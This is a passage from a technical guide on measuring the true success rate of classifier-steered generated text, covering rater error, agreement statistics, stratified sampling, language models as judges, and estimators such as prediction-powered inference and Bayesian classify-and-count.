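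Rater mistakes can also bias the measured success rate. Suppose 72% of replies meet the criterion, and each rater misjudges 10% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. Single ratings then give a success rate of 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 28%, or 67.6%, by the same formula as a classifier's pass rate. Majority votes of three give 70.8% if the mistakes are independent. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that scoring against a finite panel gives a biased estimate of the score against the correct labels, and that a bigger panel is not guaranteed to be more reliable. If most people misread the same reply, for instance, adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

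#### Reporting agreement

Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same answer, looks high whenever almost everything succeeds. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own acceptance rate but answered at random. Two raters who each accept 72% of replies would agree 60% of the time by chance (0.72² + 0.28²), so an observed agreement of 85% gives a κ of 0.63. If steering raises both acceptance rates to 92%, chance agreement rises to 85%, and the same observed agreement gives a κ of about zero. An evaluator should therefore report κ, raw agreement and acceptance rates together. Krippendorff's α is a related measure that allows more than two raters and missing ratings.

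#### More outputs or more ratings

With a fixed budget, extra ratings per output mean fewer outputs. Suppose $N$ outputs receive $K$ ratings each, outputs differ in acceptability with variance $\sigma_o^2$, and ratings of the same output vary independently with variance $\sigma_r^2$. The variance of the average rating is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_o^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{K}\right) = \frac{K\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_r^2}{NK}$$

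For a fixed total $NK$, this is smallest when $K = 1$. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from data. System rankings were more consistent when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice.

By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulated tests between two models that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could be more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item, along with measures sensitive to the spread of those responses. It also finds that accounting for each rater's habits raises the budget needed for a significant result. The formula above ignores these habits. A lenient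 rater affects every output they rate, and only adding more raters can reduce that effect.

For a plain success rate, the formula is the better guide. A reasonable compromise is to collect three ratings on each of the first 100 or so outputs, to measure agreement, and one on each of the rest. The evaluator should then average the ratings instead of taking majority votes, so that both groups estimate the same quantity.

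### Random sampling, oversampling and weights

A simple random sample gives every output the same chance of being labelled, so the share of successes in the sample directly estimates the true success rate. But the sample may contain too few of the outputs that reveal some kinds of error. Suppose the steered generator has written 10,000 customer replies, of which 9,200 pass the classifier and 800 fail. A random sample of 400 would contain about 32 failing replies, too few to measure how often the classifier rejects good ones.

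The evaluator could instead label 200 replies from each group. Say that raters accept 152 of the 200 passing replies and 50 of the 200 failing ones. The plain average is 202 out of 400, or 50.5%, which is far too low because failing replies make up half the sample but only 8% of the output. Weights correct this. Each labelled passing reply had a 1 in 46 chance of selection and so stands for 46 replies, while each failing one stands for 4:

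$$\frac{152 \times 46 + 50 \times 4}{10{,}000} = \frac{7{,}192}{10{,}000} \approx 72\%$$

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each label by its output's chance of selection, and it is unbiased as long as that chance is known and non-zero for every output. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes this estimator and several ways to allocate labels among groups, or strata.

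Oversampling the failing group makes the overall rate less precise. With the same 400 labels, the 95% margin on the overall rate is about ±4.4 points from a simple random sample and ±5.5 from the equal split, but the equal split narrows the margin on the failing group from about ±15 points to ±6. A proportional split (368 passing, 32 failing) gives ±4.2 for the overall rate. Neyman allocation, which assigns labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, gives the same margin because the two groups have similar standard deviations here.

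*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting by dividing the outputs into about ten score ranges, sampling from each in proportion to its size, and weighting the average human rating in each range by that size. Unequal allocation worked better on some of the paper's datasets, but could increase the error where human judgements varied among outputs with confident scores. This is a particular risk after guidance, when most outputs have high scores, including many of the failures. The benefit of stratifying also depends on how well the scores predict success. On image datasets, Fogliato and colleagues found that stratifying reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold in one case and not at all in another.

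Oversampling is most useful when failures are rare. If 1% of replies contain an insult, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) splits the outputs into groups and, within each group, oversamples those scored as likely errors. On a digit classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were about nine times as efficient as random ones. But on a breast-cancer dataset, oversampling by a poorly matched score without first forming groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

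An equal split also suits testing a judge at every score level. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* drew 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the judge's score levels. This sample gives a fair test of the judge on both weak and strong models, but it can't be used to estimate overall success without weights.

#### Labelling only the outputs that pass

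Labeling only passing outputs measures precision, the share of passing outputs that truly succeed, which is 76% in the example. It can't give the overall success rate, because failing outputs then have no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for that. The overall rate would be about 70% if all 800 failing replies were bad and 78% if all were good.

The range is narrow here only because so few replies fail. In the earlier example, 34 of 100 outputs passed, and 27 of those were good. Labels for the passing outputs alone would leave the overall rate of good outputs anywhere from 27% to 93%. They also wouldn't be enough to calculate the true positive rate, which depends on how many good outputs failed.

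Precision is the right figure if the system discards every failing output before anyone sees it, because precision is the true success rate of the passing outputs. The evaluator still needs labels on failing outputs to find out what the filter discards.

### How many labels are enough

For a simple random sample of $n$ outputs with success rate $p$, the 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

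If the true success rate is 70%, estimating it from 100 labels gives a margin of error of about ±9 points. With 400 labels the margin is about ±4.5 points, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Because the classifier can score every output, its pass rate adds almost no uncertainty, and the gap between the two rates has about the same margin of error as the true success rate. 100 labels are therefore enough to detect a 20-point gap but not a 5-point one.

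Comparing two systems takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 61% and 65%, this gives roughly 2,300 labels per system. Running both systems on the same prompts can reduce the number, because hard prompts then lower both rates together. If the two systems' successes have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, about 1,150 labels per system are enough.

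Several outputs from one prompt carry less information than the same number from different prompts. With $n$ labels in total, $m$ outputs per prompt, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the successes of outputs from the same prompt, the effective sample size is $n / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$. Four replies to each of 100 prompts, with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 210 independent labels. Sampling margins of error don't include mistakes by the raters.

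### Who or what supplies the ground truth

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* distinguishes criteria where people's preferences are the standard from criteria where a correct answer exists and raters' judgments are only a proxy for it. The first kind includes whether a reply seems friendly, which a sample of ordinary customers may judge better than a linguist. The second kind includes whether a legal answer is correct.

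| Source | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | criteria that need training, such as legal correctness | high cost, small samples, disagreement among themselves |
| Crowd raters | the reactions of ordinary readers | varying care, and few outputs rated by each person |
| Laboratory test | physical properties, such as binding | high cost, measurement error, sometimes only a proxy for the goal |
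| Language model as judge | very large numbers of outputs | biases and errors that it may share with the generator or the classifier |

Laboratory tests need the same care as ratings. The evaluator has to repeat measurements, just as they would collect second ratings, and decide beforehand how to count missing results. For example, if cells fail to produce a designed protein, its binding can't be measured, and leaving that protein out raises the apparent success rate.

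### Language models as judges

Many evaluators now ask a language model the question they would have asked human raters. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that this works for some tasks and fails for others, and that evaluators can't reliably tell which without human labels.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person did. On ten datasets, models sometimes passed. *LEXam* (2025) used the test on 50 law exam answers with three legal experts. For each expert, its ensemble of model judges matched the other two better than that expert did.

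That test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, replaces one with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's α. The model passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement (1 − α) of more than 10%. Of 201 pairings of a model judge with a dataset, 71 passed (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompting technique for each dataset, though choosing the best of several noisy results somewhat overstates the judges' performance.

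The outcome depended mainly on the task. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On one of these four, human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one rater with even the best judge lowered it to 0.61. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree.

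#### What to check before replacing raters

Agreement should be corrected for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement of about 85% corresponded to a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of only about 0.48. Part of the difference may arise because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while κ may include them.

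Agreement between people is the natural baseline for a judge's agreement with people, but both must be measured the same way. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The paper suggests this is likely because it compared the judge with the average of three ratings, which smooths out individual noise, but compared people with each other individually.

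A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still give the wrong success rate. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and two people each checked 90 model responses for violations of a rubric. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ of 0.71), nearly as often as the people agreed with each other (88.9%, κ of 0.76). But if all the disagreements ran in one direction, the judge's violation rate would be 13 points off. The evaluator should therefore compare the judge's acceptance rate with people's, as well as measuring agreement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay-scoring models differ widely in severity, which the usual agreement statistics do not reveal.

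A judge's errors can also be concentrated in one category. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared a judge's labels with those of one human rater. The judge matched 35 of the 38 responses the rater labelled as compliance, but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". Overall it matched 72 of 105, or 69%. A study that used this judge to measure how often a generator gives safe help would miss most of the cases this rater recognised. Because there was only one rater, the paper can't show whether the judge or the rater was wrong.

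Repeating a judgement doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Two of Norman and colleagues' judges gave nearly the same verdicts when run again, yet favoured answers in one position by more than 10 points over an even split. Pairwise judges therefore need to judge each pair in both orders. Providers can also change or withdraw a model during a study, as happened in *LLM Judges as Raters*, so each new version needs to be compared with human labels again.

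The check has to cover every generator and guidance strength being compared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Even a judge that fails these checks can be useful alongside a smaller set of human ratings. Kim (2026) proposes this combination in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, and the next section develops it.

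### Held-out classifiers as a partial check

Using a held-out classifier takes even less work. If it passes far fewer outputs than the guiding classifier does, steering may have favoured the guiding classifier's mistakes. *Mix and Match* reported both pass rates for text steered towards positive or negative sentiment. The internal classifier, which guided the text, found the intended sentiment in 94 to 96% of outputs, depending on their length, while an external classifier found it in 65 to 69%. For PPLM, an earlier method that steers by a classifier's gradient, the figures were 72 to 75% and 58 to 61%.

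The external figure isn't the true success rate either. *Mix and Match* also rewrote informal sentences as formal ones, and the external classifier classified only 9% of the human-written formal versions as formal. It classified 23% of the outputs from one version of the system as formal, so by this measure the system succeeded more than twice as often as the human writers. Testing a held-out classifier on examples with known labels would reveal this kind of failure before anyone relies on the classifier.

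Two classifiers can also differ before any strong steering. Madotto trained external classifiers on data that did not overlap with the internal classifiers' data. With only best-of-ten selection, the internal classifiers accepted 46% of chatbot replies and the external ones 33%. With the strongest steering method, they accepted 97% and 70%, so the gap roughly doubled. Only that increase can be a sign of stronger steering. Human comparisons ranked the four steering methods in the same order as the external classifiers did, which supports using those classifiers to rank methods but does not establish the actual success rates.

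Close agreement between two classifiers is weaker evidence of output quality when both learned from similar data. In *Attribute Alignment*, internal and external sentiment classifiers gave similar results, but both had learned from movie reviews. The paper had no external classifier for topics because no other dataset used the same categories.

Classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same shortcuts. Suppose 72 of 100 steered replies are good, and the guiding classifier passes 22 of the 28 bad ones because they contain "thank you so much". A held-out classifier that ignores the phrase might pass 68 good replies and 3 bad ones, for a pass rate of 71%. A held-out classifier trained on the same forum comments as the guiding classifier might pass 68 good replies and 20 bad ones, for a pass rate of 88%, which would seem to confirm the guiding classifier's 92%.

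Using a different kind of model to label outputs may not avoid correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of language-model judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automatic judge. The causes might include overly literal reading, shared training or disagreement among the human raters, but the data in that paper could not separate them.

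Where possible, a held-out classifier should be trained on different texts, labelled by different people, from the classifier that guides the outputs. Human labels are still needed to test it. Labelling only the outputs on which the two classifiers disagree would miss the errors they share, so the sample must also include outputs that both pass.

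## Estimating the true success rate from few labels and many classifier scores

People can label a few hundred outputs, while a classifier can score all of them. The labels give an unbiased estimate of the true success rate, but it is imprecise because there are so few of them. Using the classifier's scores on every output gives a precise estimate, but a biased one. An evaluator can combine the two in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the scores change the estimate.

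Take again the 10,000 steered customer replies, of which 92% pass the classifier. This time, raters label a simple random sample of 200:

| | Truly successful | Truly unsuccessful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier passes | 138 | 42 | 180 |
| Classifier fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

Using the labels alone, the estimated success rate is 142 out of 200, or 71%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29 / 200}$, or 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 77%. Any method that also uses the classifier should give a narrower interval.

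Of the labelled replies, 90% pass, compared with 92% of all replies. This gap is ordinary sampling error, since the pass rate in a random sample of 200 typically differs from the full pass rate by about two percentage points. The estimators below disagree mainly because they handle this gap differently.

### Counting passes

The simplest estimator takes the pass rate as the success rate:

$$\hat{T} = P$$

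This gives 92%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The estimate assumes that false passes and false rejections balance, but the labelled sample has 42 of one and 4 of the other. Scoring more replies would shrink the standard error without bringing the estimate closer to the true success rate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested how often such intervals miss the true win rate. They took human votes on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, and used two language models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, to predict each vote. They then split the data at random 1,000 times. A sound 90% interval should contain the true win rate in about 900 of those splits, but for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the interval from simple counting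 never contained it.

### The adjusted count

The pass-rate formula gives the pass rate for any true success rate, once the classifier's error rates are known. The adjusted count runs it backwards:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{P - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Forman proposed similar corrections for classifiers in 2008.

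The evaluator first estimates the two error rates from the labels. The true positive rate is 138/142, or 0.972, and the false positive rate is 42/58, or 0.724. Inserting them gives

$$\hat{T} = \frac{0.92 - 0.724}{0.972 - 0.724} = \frac{0.196}{0.248} \approx 79\%$$

The method assumes that the classifier's error rates on the labelled outputs also hold for the unlabelled ones. It requires the true positive rate to be higher than the false positive rate, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. If the two rates were equal, the pass rate would be the same whatever the true success rate, so it could not be used to estimate the true success rate.

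#### Why 79% is not to be trusted

This classifier passes 97% of good replies and 72% of bad ones, so its overall pass rate can only range from 72%, if every reply is bad, to 97%, if every reply is good. Because those 25 points cover every success rate from 0% to 100%, a one-point difference in pass rate corresponds to a difference of about four points in success rate.

The formula returns exactly 71% when applied to the labelled sample alone, where 90% pass. Using the full pass rate of 92%, two points higher, raises the estimate by eight points to 79%. The formula magnifies the standard error in the same way, to about 8 points, giving a 95% interval of 63% to 95%. If the sample had contained 137 true positives and 5 false negatives instead of 138 and 4, a difference of one reply, the estimate would have been 81%.

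The labels are evidence against a true success rate of 79%. At that rate, a random sample of 200 replies would contain 142 or fewer good ones less than 1% of the time. The adjusted count uses the labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates, so it does not directly use the 71% success rate among the labelled replies.

The same stretching can produce impossible estimates. The estimate is negative when the pass rate is below the false positive rate, and exceeds 100% when the pass rate is above the true positive rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch in which an automated judge found no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The adjusted defect rate was zero or below, so the correction recovered none of the 23.

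The adjusted count magnifies errors less when the classifier is better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs, each drawn from two different reviewers, were similar. On a labelled set, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. This makes the denominator 0.84, so each point of error in the judge's count becomes 1.2 points in the adjusted count. The study set the estimate to zero whenever the formula gave a negative value.

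Unlike the other estimators here, the adjusted count can use labels from a different set of outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that this works if the classifier's error rates are the same on both sets. A difference in pass rates between the sets can then reflect a real difference in success, so magnifying it is justified. When the labels are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, the difference is due to chance, and the formula still magnifies it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the adjusted count for language-model judges, along with a confidence interval and a way of allocating the labels that shortens the interval.

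### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the classifier's count and subtracts its average error, as measured on the labelled outputs. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for 1 if output $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, $n$ for the number of labelled outputs and $N$ for the number of unlabelled ones. Then

$$\hat{T} = P - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

where $P$ is the pass rate of the unlabelled outputs. In the example, 9,020 of the 9,800 unlabelled replies pass, which is again 92%. Among the labelled replies, the classifier counts 180 successes where raters count 142, so it overcounts by 38 in 200, or 19 points. Subtracting 19 from 92 gives 73%.

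The standard error has two sources. One is chance in the pass rate, which is tiny with 9,800 replies. The other is chance in the measured overcount. Each labelled reply contributes an error of +1 (42 replies), −1 (4 replies) or 0 (154 replies), and the variance of these errors is 46/200 − 0.19², or 0.194. Together they give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{9{,}800} + \frac{0.194}{200}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

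The method assumes nothing about the classifier's accuracy, only that the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Labels from before a change in guidance strength don't meet this condition, though weighting can sometimes make them usable, as a later section explains. The formula also works with probabilities instead of decisions if the evaluator replaces each $\hat{y}_i$ with $s_i$ and the pass rate with the mean predicted probability.

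Prediction-powered inference barely improves on labels alone here (3.1 points against 3.2). With a worse classifier, it would do worse than labels alone, because subtracting a noisy prediction adds noise.

#### The tuned version

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the classifier counts:

$$\hat{T}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(P - P_{\text{lab}})$$

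Here $\bar{y}$ is the success rate among the labelled outputs (71%) and $P_{\text{lab}}$ is their pass rate (90%). Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the estimate from the labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference.

The best weight is the covariance between label and prediction, divided by $(1 + n/N)$ times the variance of the prediction. For pass-or-fail decisions, Chen and colleagues show that it has a simple meaning. It is the success rate among passing outputs minus the success rate among failing ones, times $N/(N+n)$:

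$$\lambda = 0.98 \times \left(\frac{138}{180} - \frac{4}{20}\right) = 0.98 \times 0.567 \approx 0.56$$

A passing reply is about 57 percentage points more likely to be good than a failing one. The share of passing replies in the labelled sample is two points too low, so the share of good replies is probably about 1.1 points too low. Adding this to 71% gives a tuned estimate of about 72%, with a standard error of 3.0 points.

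Weighting by group, as in the previous section's stratified sample, gives the same figure, 0.92 × 138/180 + 0.08 × 4/20 = 72.1%. The only difference is that the evaluator forms the groups after drawing a simple random sample.

Fiedler shows that the adjusted count also fits the formula with $\lambda$ if the weight is 1/(TPR − FPR). In the example, that weight is 4.0, about seven times the best value.

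| Estimator | Weight on the two-point difference | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 71% | 3.2 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.56 | 72% | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 73% | 3.1 points |
| Adjusted count | 4.0 | 79% | about 8 points |
| Counting passes | (ignores the labels) | 92% | 0.3 points, plus a large bias |

Ordinary prediction-powered inference gained so little because its weight of 1 is almost as far from the best weight, 0.56, as a weight of 0, which uses the labels alone. The variance rises equally at equal distances on either side of the best weight.

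Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the tuned version on several real datasets. One task was to estimate the share of spiral galaxies among about 1.36 million images with a very accurate classifier. The tuned and ordinary versions performed practically the same, and both gave much shorter intervals than labels alone. Another task was to estimate deforestation in the Amazon from 1,596 observations. When most of the observations had labels, the ordinary version did worse than labels alone, and the tuned version did better than both.

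Chen and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail decisions and large samples, the tuned version is as precise as any standard estimator can be. Ordinary prediction-powered inference is the next most precise, and the adjusted count is less precise than both unless the classifier is perfect. In their Chatbot Arena test, with 10% of the votes as labels, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned version, 35 to 44 for the ordinary version, and 76 to 96 for the adjusted count, which is wide enough to include most possible success rates.

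Their comparison doesn't include an estimate from the labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give an interval about 25 percentage points wide, so the predictions seem to have added no precision with such weak judges and so few labels. The tuned version's guarantee of never doing worse holds for large samples, and 45 labels are too few to estimate the weight well.

### Bayesian classify-and-count

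The Bayesian method treats the true success rate and both error rates as unknown, and looks for the combinations that fit all the data together. It begins with what the labels imply about each of the three, taking every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand:

$$T \sim \text{Beta}(\text{TP}+\text{FN}+1,\ \text{FP}+\text{TN}+1)$$
$$\text{TPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\text{TP}+1,\ \text{FN}+1) \qquad \text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\text{FP}+1,\ \text{TN}+1)$$

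TP, FP, FN and TN are the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives among the labelled outputs. A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that becomes narrower as the counts grow. Each combination of the three rates predicts how many of the $N$ unlabelled outputs should pass:

$$\text{passes} \sim \text{Binomial}\big(N,\ \text{TPR} \times T + \text{FPR} \times (1-T)\big)$$

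The method gives more weight to combinations that predict the observed number well. A computer then draws thousands of combinations in proportion to their weight, and the distribution of their success rates gives the estimate and its uncertainty. The estimate always lies between 0 and 100%.

*On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) derived an earlier version of this method for a metric with known error rates. Saaro and colleagues use a later version that estimates the error rates from the labels. Like prediction-powered inference, the later version assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs.

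The method uses the same pass-rate formula as the adjusted count but isn't unstable in the same way. A pass rate of 92% could come from a true rate of 79% with a false positive rate of 0.72, or from a true rate of 72% with a false positive rate of about 0.77. The second combination fits 142 successes in 200 labels far better, so the method gives it more weight. Chen and colleagues also study the maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the single best-fitting combination under the same model. With large samples, this estimator is exactly as precise as tuned prediction-powered inference, so choosing between the tuned and Bayesian methods is mostly a matter of convenience.

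### Testing the Bayesian method on text and images

Saaro and colleagues tested the method on 600 human-labelled outputs and 60,000 automatically rated ones. Three language models each wrote 10,000 very short stories to match a given title and sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). Three image generators each produced 10,000 pictures that should contain between one and six animals of a given kind. Two computational linguists labelled 100 outputs from each of the six models. They initially agreed on 257 of the 300 stories and 277 of the 300 pictures, and settled the rest by discussion.

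Three off-the-shelf classifiers rated every output in each task. A small sentiment model, the language model Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5 rated the stories. The object detectors YOLOv8 and DETR rated the pictures, as did LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

| Generator | Raters | Classifiers' pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | small model 60.9%, Llama-3.2 72.0%, GPT-5 79.7% |
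| Llama-2-7B | 80% | small model 63.5%, Llama-3.2 71.7%, GPT-5 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | small model 59.9%, Llama-3.2 70.5%, GPT-5 74.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61% | LLaVA 56.7%, YOLOv8 60.8%, DETR 62.7% |
| Stable Cascade | 5% | LLaVA 0%, YOLOv8 10.1%, DETR 9.2% |
| FLUX.1 | 65% | LLaVA 60.7%, YOLOv8 58.8%, DETR 63.3% |

All three sentiment classifiers understated the success rates of all three language models. The two detectors overstated Stable Cascade's success rate, though this may be due to chance.

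Counting passes would have given three quite different success rates for Llama-3.3-70B. Weighting by group, as in the customer-reply example, turns the published counts into 87%, 87% and 89%. The Bayesian estimates also moved close to the raters' figures for every language model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates use the same 100 labels they are compared with. A stronger test would compare the estimates with a few thousand new labels.

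The LLaVA example showed that a classifier's true positive rate can differ between generators. The false positive rate can also differ. YOLOv8 passed 10 of the 39 wrong pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 1 of the 95 from Stable Cascade. The stories provide weaker evidence. GPT-5 rejected between 12% and 14% of the good stories from each language model, and differences that small could easily be chance.

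#### Comparing generators

Counting passes also led to false confidence about which generator was better. Counting the small sentiment model's passes gave a probability of 0 that Llama-3.3-70B beats Llama-2-7B. The probability was 0.85 based on the human labels and 0.74 using the Bayesian method with the same small model. With GPT-5, it was 0.97.

The corresponding results for pictures don't match the paper's counts. LLaVA and DETR each passed more pictures from FLUX.1 than from Stable Diffusion 3.5, yet the paper reports a probability of 1.0 that Stable Diffusion 3.5 is better, using either model's counts. The text comparisons don't have this problem, so they are more reliable.

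Some of the published error counts are also incomplete. For Llama-2-7B, the true and false positives and negatives add up to 98 instead of 100, and for Mistral-7B they add up to 96. Raters judged all the missing outputs unsuccessful. If GPT-5 had passed all four missing Mistral-7B outputs, its false positive rate there would be 25% instead of 10%. The true positive rates are unaffected, and so is the finding that GPT-5 understates success, because it comes from the pass rates, which don't depend on these counts.

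#### Limits of the test

Saaro and colleagues describe their tasks as toy tasks and their classifiers as weak, and say they chose the classifiers because they are commonly used. They pool all requests for each generator, although the language models did worse on neutral stories than on the others. With only 100 labels per generator, the estimates from human labels have 95% margins of roughly 7 to 10 points, except for Stable Cascade, where the margin is about 4.

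The study's generators received an ordinary prompt, and no classifier steered them, so none of the classifiers judged outputs selected for its approval. That kind of selection is how the false positive rate in the customer-reply example reached 0.72. The Bayesian method should still work on guided outputs, because it learns the error rates from labels on those outputs, but the study doesn't test this.

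### What a classifier's rating is worth

To measure what the automatic ratings add, Saaro and colleagues ask how many human labels alone would give an estimate as certain as the one that combines labels and ratings. They match the Bayesian posterior distribution to a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance, add its two parameters to get an effective number of labels, and subtract the 100 real labels.

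For the stories, GPT-5's ratings were worth between 87 and 104 extra human labels, depending on the generator. Llama-3.2's were worth 56 to 77, and the small sentiment model's 28 to 59. Each figure comes from about 10,000 ratings, so even at best a GPT-5 rating was worth about a hundredth of a human label. Across both tasks, the values ranged from −33 labels, for LLaVA on Stable Cascade, to 270, for DETR on FLUX.1. LLaVA passed none of the 10,000 pictures, so its ratings gave no information about how many were correct.

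The ratings are worth so little because the classifier makes mistakes, and only the labels show how many. The variance of the tuned estimator makes this precise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the classifier's decisions and the labels, $n$ labels and $N$ ratings together are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2 \frac{N}{N+n}}$$

labels. For GPT-5 and Llama-2-7B, the published counts give a $\rho^2$ of about 0.50, so 100 labels become about 200. The predicted gain of 100 is close to the 91 that Saaro and colleagues found with the Bayesian method.

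As the number of ratings grows, the effective number of labels approaches a limit of $n/(1-\rho^2)$. A million GPT-5 ratings would be worth barely two labels more than 10,000 ratings. Adding labels, however, makes the existing ratings more valuable. In a simulation with 500 labels instead of 100, GPT-5's 10,000 ratings were worth about 480 extra labels. GPT-5 therefore roughly doubled the effective number of labels, rather than adding a fixed amount per rating.

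In the customer-reply example, $\rho^2$ is only 0.14. Combining the 9,800 ratings with the 200 labels gives about the same precision as 232 labels alone, so an evaluator could do as well by labelling 32 more replies. A classifier that adds so little to the estimate may still be good enough to choose between candidates, which a later section covers.

Other studies found similarly small gains. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) combined human ratings of automatic summaries with automatic scores, and reported that this was equivalent to having 1.03 to 1.16 times as many ratings. Asking people to correct the summaries instead of rating them overall raised one of these multiples from 1.06 to 1.15.

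Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction can help more than doubling the number of labels would. The savings in their experiments were even smaller than this limit allows. DETR's much larger gain on FLUX.1 is consistent with the limit, because a detector can be better at counting animals than an image generator is at drawing the right number.

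### An interval for the gap

For a random sample, the calibration gap $P - T$ is the average of $\hat{y}_i - y_i$. With 42 false passes and 4 false rejections in a sample of 200, the gap is $(42 - 4)/200$, or 19 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.194/200}$, or 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of 13 to 25 points. Subtracting the tuned estimate (72%) from the pass rate of all the replies (92%) instead gives a gap of 20 points, with an interval of 14 to 26. Both intervals are well above zero, so the classifier overpredicts the success rate.

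The standard error has to account for the two rates coming from the same outputs. An evaluator who treated the labelled replies' 90% pass rate and 71% success rate as coming from separate samples would get a standard error of 3.8 points, which is too large. To estimate the gap based on the mean predicted probability, $M - T$, the evaluator averages $s_i - y_i$ over the labelled outputs. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

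These formulas assume independent outputs. When several outputs share a prompt, or the estimator is more complicated, the bootstrap is safer. It resamples the data with replacement and repeats the whole calculation thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) adapts this to prediction-powered inference by resampling both the labelled and the unlabelled outputs, and includes a tuned version.

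The evaluator should resample whole groups of related outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled complete papers, 82 at a time, because pairs from the same paper resemble each other. For customer replies, the evaluator would resample prompts, each with all of its replies.

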